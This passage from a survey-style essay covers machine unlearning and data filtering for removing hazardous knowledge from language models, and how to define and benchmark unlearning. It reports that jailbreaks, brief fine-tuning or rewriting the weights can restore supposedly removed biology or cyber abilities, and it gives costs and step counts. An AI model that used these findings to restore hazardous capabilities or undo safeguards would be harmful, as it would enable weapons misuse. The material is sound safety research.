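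The test nevertheless became a standard way to evaluate unlearning. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still uses accuracy on WMDP and MMLU to evaluate a method on Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. Reusing the setup makes methods easier to compare, but it also keeps the original test's limited assumptions about what an attacker needs.

### Why not train the model to refuse?

In early 2024 the main safeguard against such requests was refusal training, which trains a model to decline them. The hazardous knowledge stays in the model, so a jailbreak can still extract it, and fine-tuning can undo the refusals. Li and colleagues argued that unlearning offers protection even when these attacks succeed, because a jailbroken model can't reveal information it no longer contains. In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety drew a sharper contrast, stating that existing safeguards only suppress hazardous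 knowledge while unlearning removes it "from the model altogether".

The online essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* makes a similar argument more carefully. If the worry is that a model has memorised information useful for building bioweapons, removing that information from the weights would address it. The argument is sound, but it depends on the information actually being gone. RMU's resistance to two attempted jailbreaks and to simple classifiers was encouraging evidence of this, though far from proof.

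Li and colleagues also considered data filtering, but objected that most people who use a model have no say in its original training and that later fine-tuning can reintroduce what a filter kept out. A company can apply unlearning after all other training, just before it releases the model to the public.

A model that has unlearned virology is as useless to a vaccine researcher as it is to an attacker. Refusal training can partly avoid this problem, because a model that refuses can in principle take account of who is asking and why. To preserve legitimate uses, Li and colleagues proposed offering the treated model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The company would have to verify these users' identities and intentions. Safety would then also depend on those checks and on keeping the original model secure.

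### From the paper to a government report

In May 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made the case for unlearning to governments when it published the interim *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024). The 75 experts involved included a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The report was the forerunner of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Under the heading "Removing hazardous capabilities", it states that unlearning can help remove certain undesirable capabilities. It adds that removing those that could help people make explosives, chemical weapons or biological weapons, or carry out cyberattacks, would improve safety.

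The report's writing group included Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote the WMDP paper, and Stephen Casper, who had worked with Lynch on the tests that showed how much knowledge of Harry Potter remained after unlearning. With both sides of the evidence represented, the passage describes the promise of unlearning but warns that it often fails to work robustly and can damage knowledge worth keeping.

The paper also notes that researchers first proposed unlearning to protect "privacy and copyright". This is only partly right, because Cao and Yang's original reasons did not include copyright. The passage moves from undoing the influence of training data to removing capabilities, without mentioning that removing capabilities needs a different test.

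It sets a demanding standard for that goal. Ideally, an unlearned model should be unable to show the unwanted behaviour under attacks designed to extract knowledge, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, or after a small amount of fine-tuning. RMU had already failed a test with more fine-tuning in its developers' experiments.

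## From forgetting to resisting retraining, 2024–2026

The interim report called for forgetting that would survive a small amount of fine-tuning, but over the next two years researchers found that brief further training often restored what a model had unlearned. They call this relearning. It isn't a failure under the privacy definition, but it can make unlearning pointless for a biosecurity agency, because a model that fails every question on hazardous virology offers little protection if someone can restore its knowledge in an afternoon.

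Catastrophic-risk researchers therefore began to require that the removed knowledge be hard to restore, in addition to the original requirement that the model no longer answer. They call this tamper resistance, meaning the effort it takes someone who can alter the model's weights to undo a safeguard. They measure it in training steps (single adjustments of the weights), tokens of training text or money.

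A low test score is a poor guide to tamper resistance. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared RMU, which Li and colleagues had tested on WMDP, with a method of their own that works during training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In models with 521 million weights, RMU reduced performance on medical questions slightly more than the new method did. But the RMU model needed only 0.16 million tokens of further training to predict medical papers as well as an untreated model, while the model trained with the new method needed 1.58 million.

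### Why open weights make this the test

Li and colleagues designed their safeguard for companies that keep control of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write that the "defining challenge" of safety for open-weight models is that anyone who downloads one can modify it arbitrarily. The developer can't see what people do with their copies or fix a safeguard that turns out to be weak. An attacker who fails on the day of release can try again a year later with better tools.

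Safeguards can also disappear by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method applied after the main training that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model for a harmless, unrelated purpose, as many organisations do with open models.

O'Brien and colleagues quote one explanation for such failures from earlier work by Jain and colleagues. On this account, fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that hides the ability, and a little more training can get through it. If this is right, safeguards added at the end of training will tend to be shallow whatever their design.

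### Keeping knowledge out

Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data, so the model has no hidden ability that later training could revive. Li and colleagues had objected that most users of a model have no say in its original training. However, the developer of an open-weight model does.

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, built a two-stage filter. A language model first extracted technical terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. A program then searched the training data and passed any document with fewer than two of these terms. About 92% of documents passed. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, screened the rest. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

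They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. For a third, they used the same strict rule in the main stage, but in a final, shorter stage they used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the rule would have dropped. The filtered models are in effect retraining baselines for a field of science. Li and colleagues had no such baseline when they tested RMU.

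The team also found that always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so a model can score well above chance even if it has learned no virology. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version of 1,076 questions that hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer.

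On the version of the test without visible options, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but retained slightly more knowledge than models with circuit breaking. Tests of general knowledge outside biology showed no clear loss. The difference was larger under further training, where the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training.

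Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made the models worse at this, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood every attack the team tried. The same weakness could be useful on a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a restricted database only for approved users, such as vaccine researchers. The company would then not need the second, untreated model that Li and colleagues had proposed.

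Teaching the model falsehoods didn't add to the protection. The team had another model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the altered papers into the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because the fake papers taught them enough vocabulary to exploit clues in the questions.

Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as the details of a laboratory technique. A model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, from almost anywhere, because neither depends on particular facts. This hypothesis fits the results so far,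 but their own experiments covered only biology.

### Filtering words instead of documents

If one sentence on a page about growing vegetables in water mentions salmonella, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the whole page or keep that sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

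Billions of tokens are too many to label by hand. Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and picked out about 600 that responded to medical content. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They also included neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that the label could cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". They then used these labels to train a much smaller classifier that could go through the entire training set with little compute.

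They used the labels in two ways. With loss masking, the model still sees the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also skips this training, but replaces the tokens with a blank placeholder.

For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced ability in biology less than removing documents did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For the document-filtered model, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

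Rathi and Radford also measured how much further training each model needed to match the unfiltered one on medical text. At the largest size, token removal took 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many and document filtering 1.5 times as many. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size.

The last of those ratios is much smaller than the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues reported for filtering documents. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and filters, and one measured recovery by answers to questions while the other measured it by text prediction. There is no single figure for how much better filtering is than unlearning.

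Rathi and Radford tested whether models whose training data had been filtered to remove medical content could still learn to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model did better because it only has to notice words it was never trained to predict. The filtered models were much less able to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily allow questions on one and refuse questions on the other.

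### Suppression during training

Filtering medical documents out of the training data doesn't teach a model how to behave on medical topics, and the model can still learn some medicine from the documents that remain. Glarou and Jaggi used some of the removed documents as negative examples. They ranked the training documents by medical content and removed the top ones until 20% of the tokens were gone. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they ran one step of reverse training on the most medical of the removed documents.

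Reverse training did limited harm to other subjects here, although it had ruined models in the Harry Potter and TOFU experiments, where it was applied after ordinary training. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the ordinary steps keep supporting useful predictions while the reverse steps oppose medical ones. They also kept separate records of recent adjustments for the two kinds of step. The training program uses these records to decide how to change each weight. When they let both kinds of step share the records in a small model, its error rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47 on medical text and by 25.60 instead of 0.57 on biology. The model looked far more ignorant of medicine, but it was no harder to retrain.

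The table gives the millions of tokens of further training that each model needed to match the unfiltered model on medical papers:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05× |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07× |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53× |
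| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36× |

The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times to over 20 times. This trend is somewhat uncertain because Glarou and Jaggi changed the settings at the largest size to keep general performance comparable, and they trained each model only once. On medical exam questions, as opposed to medical papers, token filtering had caught up with DETER by the end of the retraining. Even the most resistant model in the table regained its medical knowledge quickly, since 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the amount used in its original training.

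### How costly is costly?

O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 10,000 fine-tuning steps isn't many in absolute terms. A person who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computation needed to undo the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. This estimate assumes the person already has suitable training material, and Maiwald and colleagues note that some people may also lack the skill to fine-tune a language model.

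The main obstacle to relearning may be getting the material. Even WMDP's fairly harmless material was expensive to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But nobody knows how relearning depends on the quality of the material, so this protection is hard to quantify. It also depends on what material is available in the outside world, which the developer doesn't control.

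Protein language models are a case from biology where most of the data is already public. They learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. They are usually open-weight. As a precaution, Evo 2 and ESM3-open were trained without data on many viruses. Maiwald and colleagues trained versions of another design, ESM-2, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and compared versions trained on viral proteins with versions trained without them.

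The filter was selective, and its effect grew with model size. One test correlates the predicted effects of mutations with the measured ones, and a perfect score is 1. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Excluding one group of viruses from training also had little effect on the model's performance on other groups.

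But further training restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in rented computing time. It took at least 30 times as much computation at 3 billion parameters as at 150 million, so Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Rathi and Radford's results were less reassuring. Their larger language models needed a smaller share of the original training computation to relearn. Part of the difference may be that Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, whereas every protein model trained on the same amount.

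Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data may also be necessary. They find some encouragement for data controls in their results, since the models needed examples from a viral family to perform well on it.

### Filtering in a large commercial model

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had filtered the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, but kept general coding skills. The company said its aim was "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

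Moonshot aimed to avoid giving attackers anything better than they could already get, rather than to reduce the model's performance to chance, as in the biology experiments. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a similar version without the cuts solved 90.5%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. On these figures, Moonshot met its aim, since its released model scored lower than DeepSeek's.

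The filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the filtered version still made about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's gain. Much of the skill needed to break into software probably comes from general programming and practice at long tasks, both of which Moonshot wanted to keep. In this respect cybersecurity looks more like high-school chemistry, which a developer can't remove without damaging the model, than like expert virology.

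The timing of the filter matters too. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the cuts couldn't remove what K3 had already learned about hacking from its original data. The models in *Deep Ignorance* never learned the filtered material, so their results don't carry over directly.

Moonshot's percentages also describe the model as released. They measure whether the model performs the task, which is the older question, but not how much training would restore the missing ability. The amount of training matters for an open-weight model because, as AsiaOne notes, the developer has less power to monitor use or update safeguards once the files have spread. Reporting on the earlier K3, The Decoder quoted a warning that the improving hacking skills of such models carry a danger of misuse that is "persistent and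 irreversible".

### Missing information and recovery time

The case for filtering rests on the idea that a model can't quickly recover what it never learned. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) showed that this can't serve as a guarantee. The paper measured what the weights contain by mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. If a developer leaves out a set of harmful examples completely, the mutual information between the weights and those examples is zero. The paper proved that this number doesn't set a minimum on recovery time.

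Their simplest example is a model with a single parameter, θ, which is also its answer to every question. It trains on one harmful example, whose correct answer Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and several harmless examples, whose correct answer is always 0. The loss is half the squared distance between θ and the correct answer. Each training step moves θ a fixed fraction η of the way towards that example's correct answer.

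Suppose that η is 0.5, θ starts at 0, and training takes five steps. If the harmful example comes at position p, the final weight is

θ = η × (1 − η)^(5 − p) × Y

If the harmful example comes last, θ ends at 0.5 × Y. If it comes first, the four harmless examples that follow each halve its effect, and θ ends at 0.03125 × Y. Either way, the sign of θ determines Y, so θ holds exactly one bit of information about Y.

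Now someone retrains the model on the harmful example, again with a step size of 0.5. Each step halves the distance to Y, which divides the loss by four. The table below shows the results if recovery means a loss of 0.01 or less. The last column applies the same arithmetic to a model that never saw the harmful example.

| | Harmful example last | Harmful example first | Harmful example left out |
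|---|---|---|---|
| Information about Y in the weight | 1 bit | 1 bit | None |
| Loss before relearning | 0.125 | 0.469 | 0.5 |
| After 1 step | 0.031 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| After 2 steps | 0.0078 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| After 3 steps | – | 0.0073 | 0.0078 |
| Steps to recover | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The first two models hold the same information but recover at different speeds. The second and third recover equally fast, although one has never seen the harmful example. The result depends on perfectly precise numbers, since rounding could erase a very small θ and the information in its sign. In experiments with a language model of 160 million parameters, the model tended to relearn a block of target data faster the later that block came in the training. This is consistent with the result, though the experiments did not measure the information the model held.

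An unlearning method that only requires uninformative outputs could produce either a model that relearns in one training step or one that never relearns through the same kind of training, and testing the outputs couldn't distinguish them. For example, a model might multiply its input, either +1 or −1, by two weights, a and b, when the correct answer is the input itself. With a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer, but one training step with a step size of 1 changes a to 1 and makes the model perfect. With a = 0 and b = 0, the output is also always 0, but the same kind of training never changes either weight.

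### A second look at *Deep Ignorance*

Many different settings of a large network's weights give exactly the same outputs, just as 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 give the same product. Training changes some of these versions faster than others. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of two models from *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered one and the one with the strictest filter, without changing what either model did. They then trained each version on part of WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps and tested it on 100 others.

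| Version | Steps to first reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Final score on the training questions | Final score on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

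After its weights were rewritten, the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. When the unfiltered model was slowed, it took longer than the filtered model originally had. Rosati and colleagues therefore describe the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* as an artefact of how the weights happened to represent the model, and suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once this is accounted for.

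The experiment is too small to establish that. It used one pair of models, each trained three times with only the order of the training questions changed. It stopped after 293 steps, while the original tests went up to 10,000, so it covers only the start of relearning. In their detailed discussion, Rosati and colleagues limit the conclusion to "these runs and budget". On the questions held back from training, the faster filtered model still finished six points behind the unfiltered one, but this gap is uncertain because there were only 100 questions and three runs.

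Rosati and colleagues argue that any guarantee has to hold for the fastest-learning version of a model that an attacker can easily reach. By that rule, the fair comparison is between the fastest filtered model and the fastest unfiltered one, but they sped up only the filtered model. The unfiltered model might also have learned faster with different weights, which could restore some of filtering's advantage. Slowing the unfiltered model shows that the ranking can change, but it wouldn't protect anyone, because an attacker could rewrite the weights again.

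They found a larger effect in a small language model from which they had scrubbed two categories of news. In a single run, rewriting its weights cut the relearning time from 280 steps to 25. Another copy, which had never been trained to recognise the news categories, learned the two faster than the scrubbed model did, in about 75 steps compared with an average of 252. This comparison is rough because the two copies weren't equally good at other categories.

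The mathematical result doesn't depend on any of these experiments. Filtering may still slow relearning in practice, and Rosati and colleagues accept that it can be useful. To guarantee slower relearning, a developer would have to prove a limit on how much progress an attacker can make at every stage of retraining, including after changes to the weights that don't affect the outputs.

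## The dispute over what "unlearning" should mean, 2024–2026

By 2026 a researcher could report successful unlearning because a model matched a retrained one, because it did badly on questions about virology, or because the lost knowledge took a long time to restore. A method can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Between December 2024 and mid-2026, four groups tried to clear up the confusion. Two of them divided the research into nearly the same two categories but used the word "unlearning" for opposite ones.

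A hypothetical request shows how the four proposals differ. A model's training data includes 1,000 papers on hazardous virology. A biosecurity agency finds ten of them and gives them to the company as the forget set, so the other 990 stay in the training data. The model scores 64% on a hazardous virology test where guessing would score 25%. It would score 63% if retrained without the ten papers and 30% if retrained without all 1,000.

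### Removal, suppression and five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues released their paper in December 2024 and published a version at NeurIPS in 2025. They trace the confusion to the arrival of generative AI. Early research on unlearning tried only to remove the influence of training examples on classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Generative models can produce an enormous range of outputs, so people also wanted to prevent some of those outputs and called this unlearning too.

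They separate the two goals as removal and suppression, and describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do:

1. Suppression can't replace removal. If a law requires a company to take data out of a model, a filter that hides the data will probably not be enough.
2. Removal doesn't guarantee suppression. To stop a model from drawing Spiderman, a company could delete every copyrighted picture of him, but photographs of people in Halloween costumes would remain. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but would remove far too much.
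3. A model is not the same as its outputs. A company may delete a patient's record, yet a user who types in her age and address may still get a correct guess about her illness, because the model has learned from similar patients.
4. Outputs are not the same as what people do with them. A harmless detail about one chemical reaction may be the only piece that someone with a recipe for a toxic molecule still lacks.
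5. Unlearning has side effects. Removing one set of facts can change a model's answers about subjects that seem unrelated.

In the virology case, retraining without the ten papers removes their influence perfectly but lowers the score by only one point. A filter might block far more of the dangerous answers while leaving the influence of all 1,000 papers in the weights. The mismatches explain why the agency's request fails, but not which papers it should list instead. Bogen and colleagues advise researchers to test each method against a particular law or policy, and suspect that in many cases people really want suppression. They also doubt that suppression should be called "unlearning", since it has more in common with alignment, the training that steers a model towards the behaviour its developer wants.

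### Three senses of forgetting

Aslam and colleagues start from what the affected person can reasonably demand. They distinguish three senses of unlearning, from strongest to weakest:

- The model never had the information, or is exactly as it would be if it never had.
- The model had the information and has lost it, but imperfectly, so traces may remain.
- The model still has the information, but the system withholds it.

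Approximate unlearning fits the middle sense of "unlearning", and filters fit the weakest. When users found that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, could reproduce public code almost exactly, GitHub added a filter for exact matches instead of retraining the model. Aslam and colleagues think people may object to such a solution even if the filter never fails. They compare the filter to a state's promise never to use its records of citizens' movements, when the citizens object to the state having those records at all.

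Aslam and colleagues base their argument for the strongest sense of "unlearning" on the principle that "ought" implies "can". It is unfair to demand that a friend erase an embarrassing memory, because people can't forget on request, but a company can retrain a model, so it may be fair to demand that the company erase something from it. Stability AI retrained its model for Stable Diffusion 2.0, leaving out most of the sexually explicit images in the earlier data but keeping the work of artists who had objected to its use. Aslam and colleagues want developers to state which sense they are aiming for and to justify anything weaker than the strongest.

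The three senses rank how thoroughly a model forgets something, but how a method ranks depends on what the model is meant to forget. Retraining without the ten virology papers achieves the strongest sense if the target is the papers themselves. If the target is hazardous virology, it doesn't achieve even the weakest, because the model still answers the questions. This is less of a problem in the cases they discuss. In one, an invented man named Dorian wants a language model to forget false accusations of fraud from a few online posts, and he can identify the exact posts.

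### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues (April 2026) put this question at the centre of their proposal. Training reduces a model's errors on particular examples, while learning means doing well on new examples of the same kind. They therefore call it "untraining" to undo the effect of the examples in the forget set, and "unlearning" to undo the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent. Each term has its own reference model:

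Untraining: A(D∖S)

Unlearning: A(D∖S_full)

A is the training procedure, D the training data and S the forget set. S_full contains every example in D of the behaviour that S illustrates. In the virology case, S is the ten papers and S_full is all 1,000. Lowering the score to 30% achieves unlearning but goes much too far for untraining, which should leave the score at 63%. If the agency found and listed all 1,000 papers, the two goals would be the same. If the model learned nothing from the ten papers that it didn't also learn from the others, untraining them would require no change to the model.

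Experiments on corrupted training data support the distinction. Goel and colleagues (2024), cited by Triantafillou and colleagues, tested what happens when a developer finds only some of the corrupted examples. Methods that worked when the forget set contained all of them failed badly when it contained only a sample. Nobody yet knows how large the sample has to be for a given method, and the proposal lists this among the questions obscured by the shared name.

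The definition of unlearning is also limited to behaviour that comes from a well-defined set of examples. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because they have no such set. Dangerous knowledge that a model can assemble from ordinary chemistry lessons seems to lack one too. The definition also doesn't require the knowledge to be hard to restore. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data come close to the definition's reference model for hazardous biology, but an attacker could still teach them the subject.

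### Keeping the word for deletion

In a 2026 ICML paper, Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Untraining requires the company to specify the forget set precisely and produce a model close to one retrained without that set. By this definition, a virology model that scores 63% has unlearned the ten papers, and the agency is asking for something other than unlearning.

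They call the agency's aim policy-defined behaviour control, because somebody has to decide where the forbidden area ends. A rule against helping people make bombs might cover only step-by-step instructions, or it might cover much of chemistry. The training data can't settle this. Instead of "unlearning", Yoon and colleagues suggest names that describe what each method does:

- Suppression lowers the probability of chosen outputs. Reverse training and negative preference optimisation belong here.
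- Obfuscation scrambles the model's internal processing of a subject, as RMU does.
- Editing replaces one answer with another, as the Harry Potter method does.
- Refusal trains the model to say that it doesn't know or won't answer.
- Inference-time intervention leaves the weights alone and controls the system around them, for example with a filter.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, instead classify the same methods by what their designers intended, so they put reverse training and negative preference optimisation under removal. They add that many methods meant for removal may work like suppression in practice. The two groups of researchers therefore largely agree on the evidence, though they label the methods differently.

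Reserving "unlearning" for deletion doesn't always make the task easier. Suppose a company trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by a competitor's model, and this makes it better at mathematics in general. Yoon and colleagues hold that if a model retrained without the solutions would be worse at mathematics, the unlearned model must become worse too, and that refusing to repeat the solutions isn't enough. Likewise, if one of the ten virology papers were the only source for a laboratory technique, the model would have to lose any skill it had gained from that paper.

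Researchers also dispute whether retraining a model without an example removes enough of that example's influence. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, read the original definition as requiring a model to lose all of an example's influence, including influence shared with similar examples. They built image collections with slightly altered copies of chosen pictures, and a set of questions and answers with paraphrases. They tested the image models by trying to reconstruct the chosen picture from the model before and after unlearning. Most methods left some of the influence in place, and so did retraining without the chosen picture.

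Under the definition that Yoon and colleagues defend, retraining can't fail in this way, because whatever remains comes from data the company was entitled to keep. That seems right for the ten papers if the other 990 are unobjectionable. It is less satisfying if the similar examples are paraphrases of one woman's medical record, because she would want those deleted too. The better remedy in that case would be to search for copies before finalizing the forget set.

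### What the benchmarks measure

Yoon and colleagues applied their definition to four common benchmarks and found that only TOFU measures forgetting mainly by comparison with a retrained model. Even there, the comparison depends on how people use the benchmark. Two later papers, by Yuan and colleagues and by Wuerkaixi and colleagues (both 2025), dropped the retrained model and counted forgetting as successful when the unlearned model no longer gave the original answers.

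MUSE uses a retrained model as the standard only for privacy leakage. For verbatim text and knowledge, it counts lower overlap as better. The paper also reports the retrained model's overlap scores, so readers can make those comparisons themselves.

RWKU tests whether a model has lost real-world knowledge, using fill-in-the-blank and ordinary questions, membership inference, and prompts designed to draw out hidden answers. It has no retrained model for comparison, so Yoon and colleagues conclude that it measures how robustly a method suppresses knowledge. They classify WMDP as a test of capability suppression because it measures accuracy on hazardous subjects and its target is not a defined part of the training data.

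RWKU and WMDP are still useful tests despite these findings. A biosecurity agency, for example, would learn more from WMDP than from TOFU. But when researchers promise to delete data and report only that a model stopped answering, they haven't shown that the data is gone. Relying on that result also favours methods built to block answers, since they directly optimise what the benchmark measures.

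A model's failure to answer is weak evidence that it has deleted the information, even if the model is simple. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. They identified features in the middle layers that were specific to the forgotten class and strengthened them while the model ran. For most methods, the model could then recognise the class again.

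Yoon and colleagues ask researchers who claim deletion to name a reference model and explain where it came from. If full retraining is too expensive, they accept a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the disputed data entered training. They also want researchers to test skills that the forget set may have taught, using problems from outside that set.

### Why membership inference is the wrong test for dangerous knowledge

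A membership inference test on the ten virology papers checks whether the model responds to them as it does to papers it was trained on. After successful untraining it does not, so the model passes. It retains what it learned from the other 990 papers and scores 63% on hazardous virology. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the same test might well succeed on papers outside the forget set, which would show that the model had been trained on the subject.

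The forget set may also never have been in the training data, in which case an accurate membership test would give the desired result, that the set is absent, before any unlearning. The agency needs to know whether the model can help with virology, regardless of where its knowledge came from.

Membership inference suits privacy better, though its results depend on who is attacking and which records the tester picks. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes evaluation tests, which usually assume access to the weights, from realistic attacks, which often assume only the ability to send queries. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) finds that nearly all evaluations pick records at random. Models memorise some records much more than others, so a random sample underestimates the risk to the people whose records are most exposed.

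When unlearning is used for safety, Barez and colleagues warn against relying on any small set of measures, because researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by prompting the model, analysing its internal workings or briefly fine-tuning it. A relearning test can serve both purposes, but with different pass marks. Yoon and colleagues would pass a model if it relearns no faster than a retrained model would. The agency needs relearning to be expensive in absolute terms, so it would not accept a retrained model that someone could teach virology for under $100.

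### A result that depends on the order of training

If the retrained model is the standard, researchers also need to know whether a method that needs little compute can match it. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, proved that what they call local methods, which adjust the weights using only the forget set, can't do so reliably. Basic reverse training is one such method. Local methods are attractive because the compute they need doesn't grow with the rest of the training data.

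Developers train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on following instructions, then on mathematics. Running the same stages in a different order produces different weights.

A model with a single weight, which starts at 0, shows why this matters. Each training stage moves the weight halfway towards the value that fits that stage's data, which is 1 for dataset A and 0 for dataset B. The company then wants to unlearn B by reverse training, where each step moves the weight away from 0 by 10% of its current value.

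| | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A | Retrained on A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before unlearning | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After 7 steps of reverse training | 0.49 | 0.97 | – |

The model trained on A and then B needs about seven steps to match the retrained model. The other model already matches it, and the same seven steps nearly double its weight. A company that knew what A had taught the model could stop at 0.5, but a local method can use only the current weight and dataset B.

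Yu and colleagues proved a general version for linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. They measured the difference between two models as the average squared distance between their predictions. After enough steps of reverse training, the difference between models trained in opposite orders is at least

C × (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where t is the number of steps, and C and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data, the step size and the original difference between the models. The difference therefore grows exponentially. Once it is large enough, at most one of the two models can be close to any single retrained model.

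They then tested five language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained four versions of each on the same four datasets, which covered instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The versions differed only in when the refusal data came, so retraining without it would involve the same three stages in the same order for all four. When they unlearned the refusals with three local methods, the versions diverged within a few steps. The effect on mathematical accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between some versions. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest in the version trained on the refusal data last.

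Training order also affected how far the forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two differently worded harmful answers to each of 40 unsafe requests, along with a refusal, and then unlearned one of the harmful wordings. Models trained in four of the six orders tested lost only the targeted wording, while those trained in the other two lost both. In the terms of Triantafillou and colleagues, the same algorithm removed either one example or something broader, depending partly on the model's training history.

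The proof covers linear regression and one local method, and the experiments extend the finding to only a few others. The result doesn't apply to methods that also use the data to be kept, prepare for deletion during training as SISA does, or come with a certificate based on stronger assumptions. Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can have at most two of three properties: it doesn't depend on the order of training, it uses only the forget set, and it matches retraining. A company that knows its training history and has kept its data has more options than an outsider working on a downloaded model.

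### What each community needs

The proposals and tests together give this comparison:

| | Privacy | Copyright | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The influence of specified records | Protected expression in outputs, and in some courts copies in the weights | The ability to help with hazardous tasks, whatever its source |
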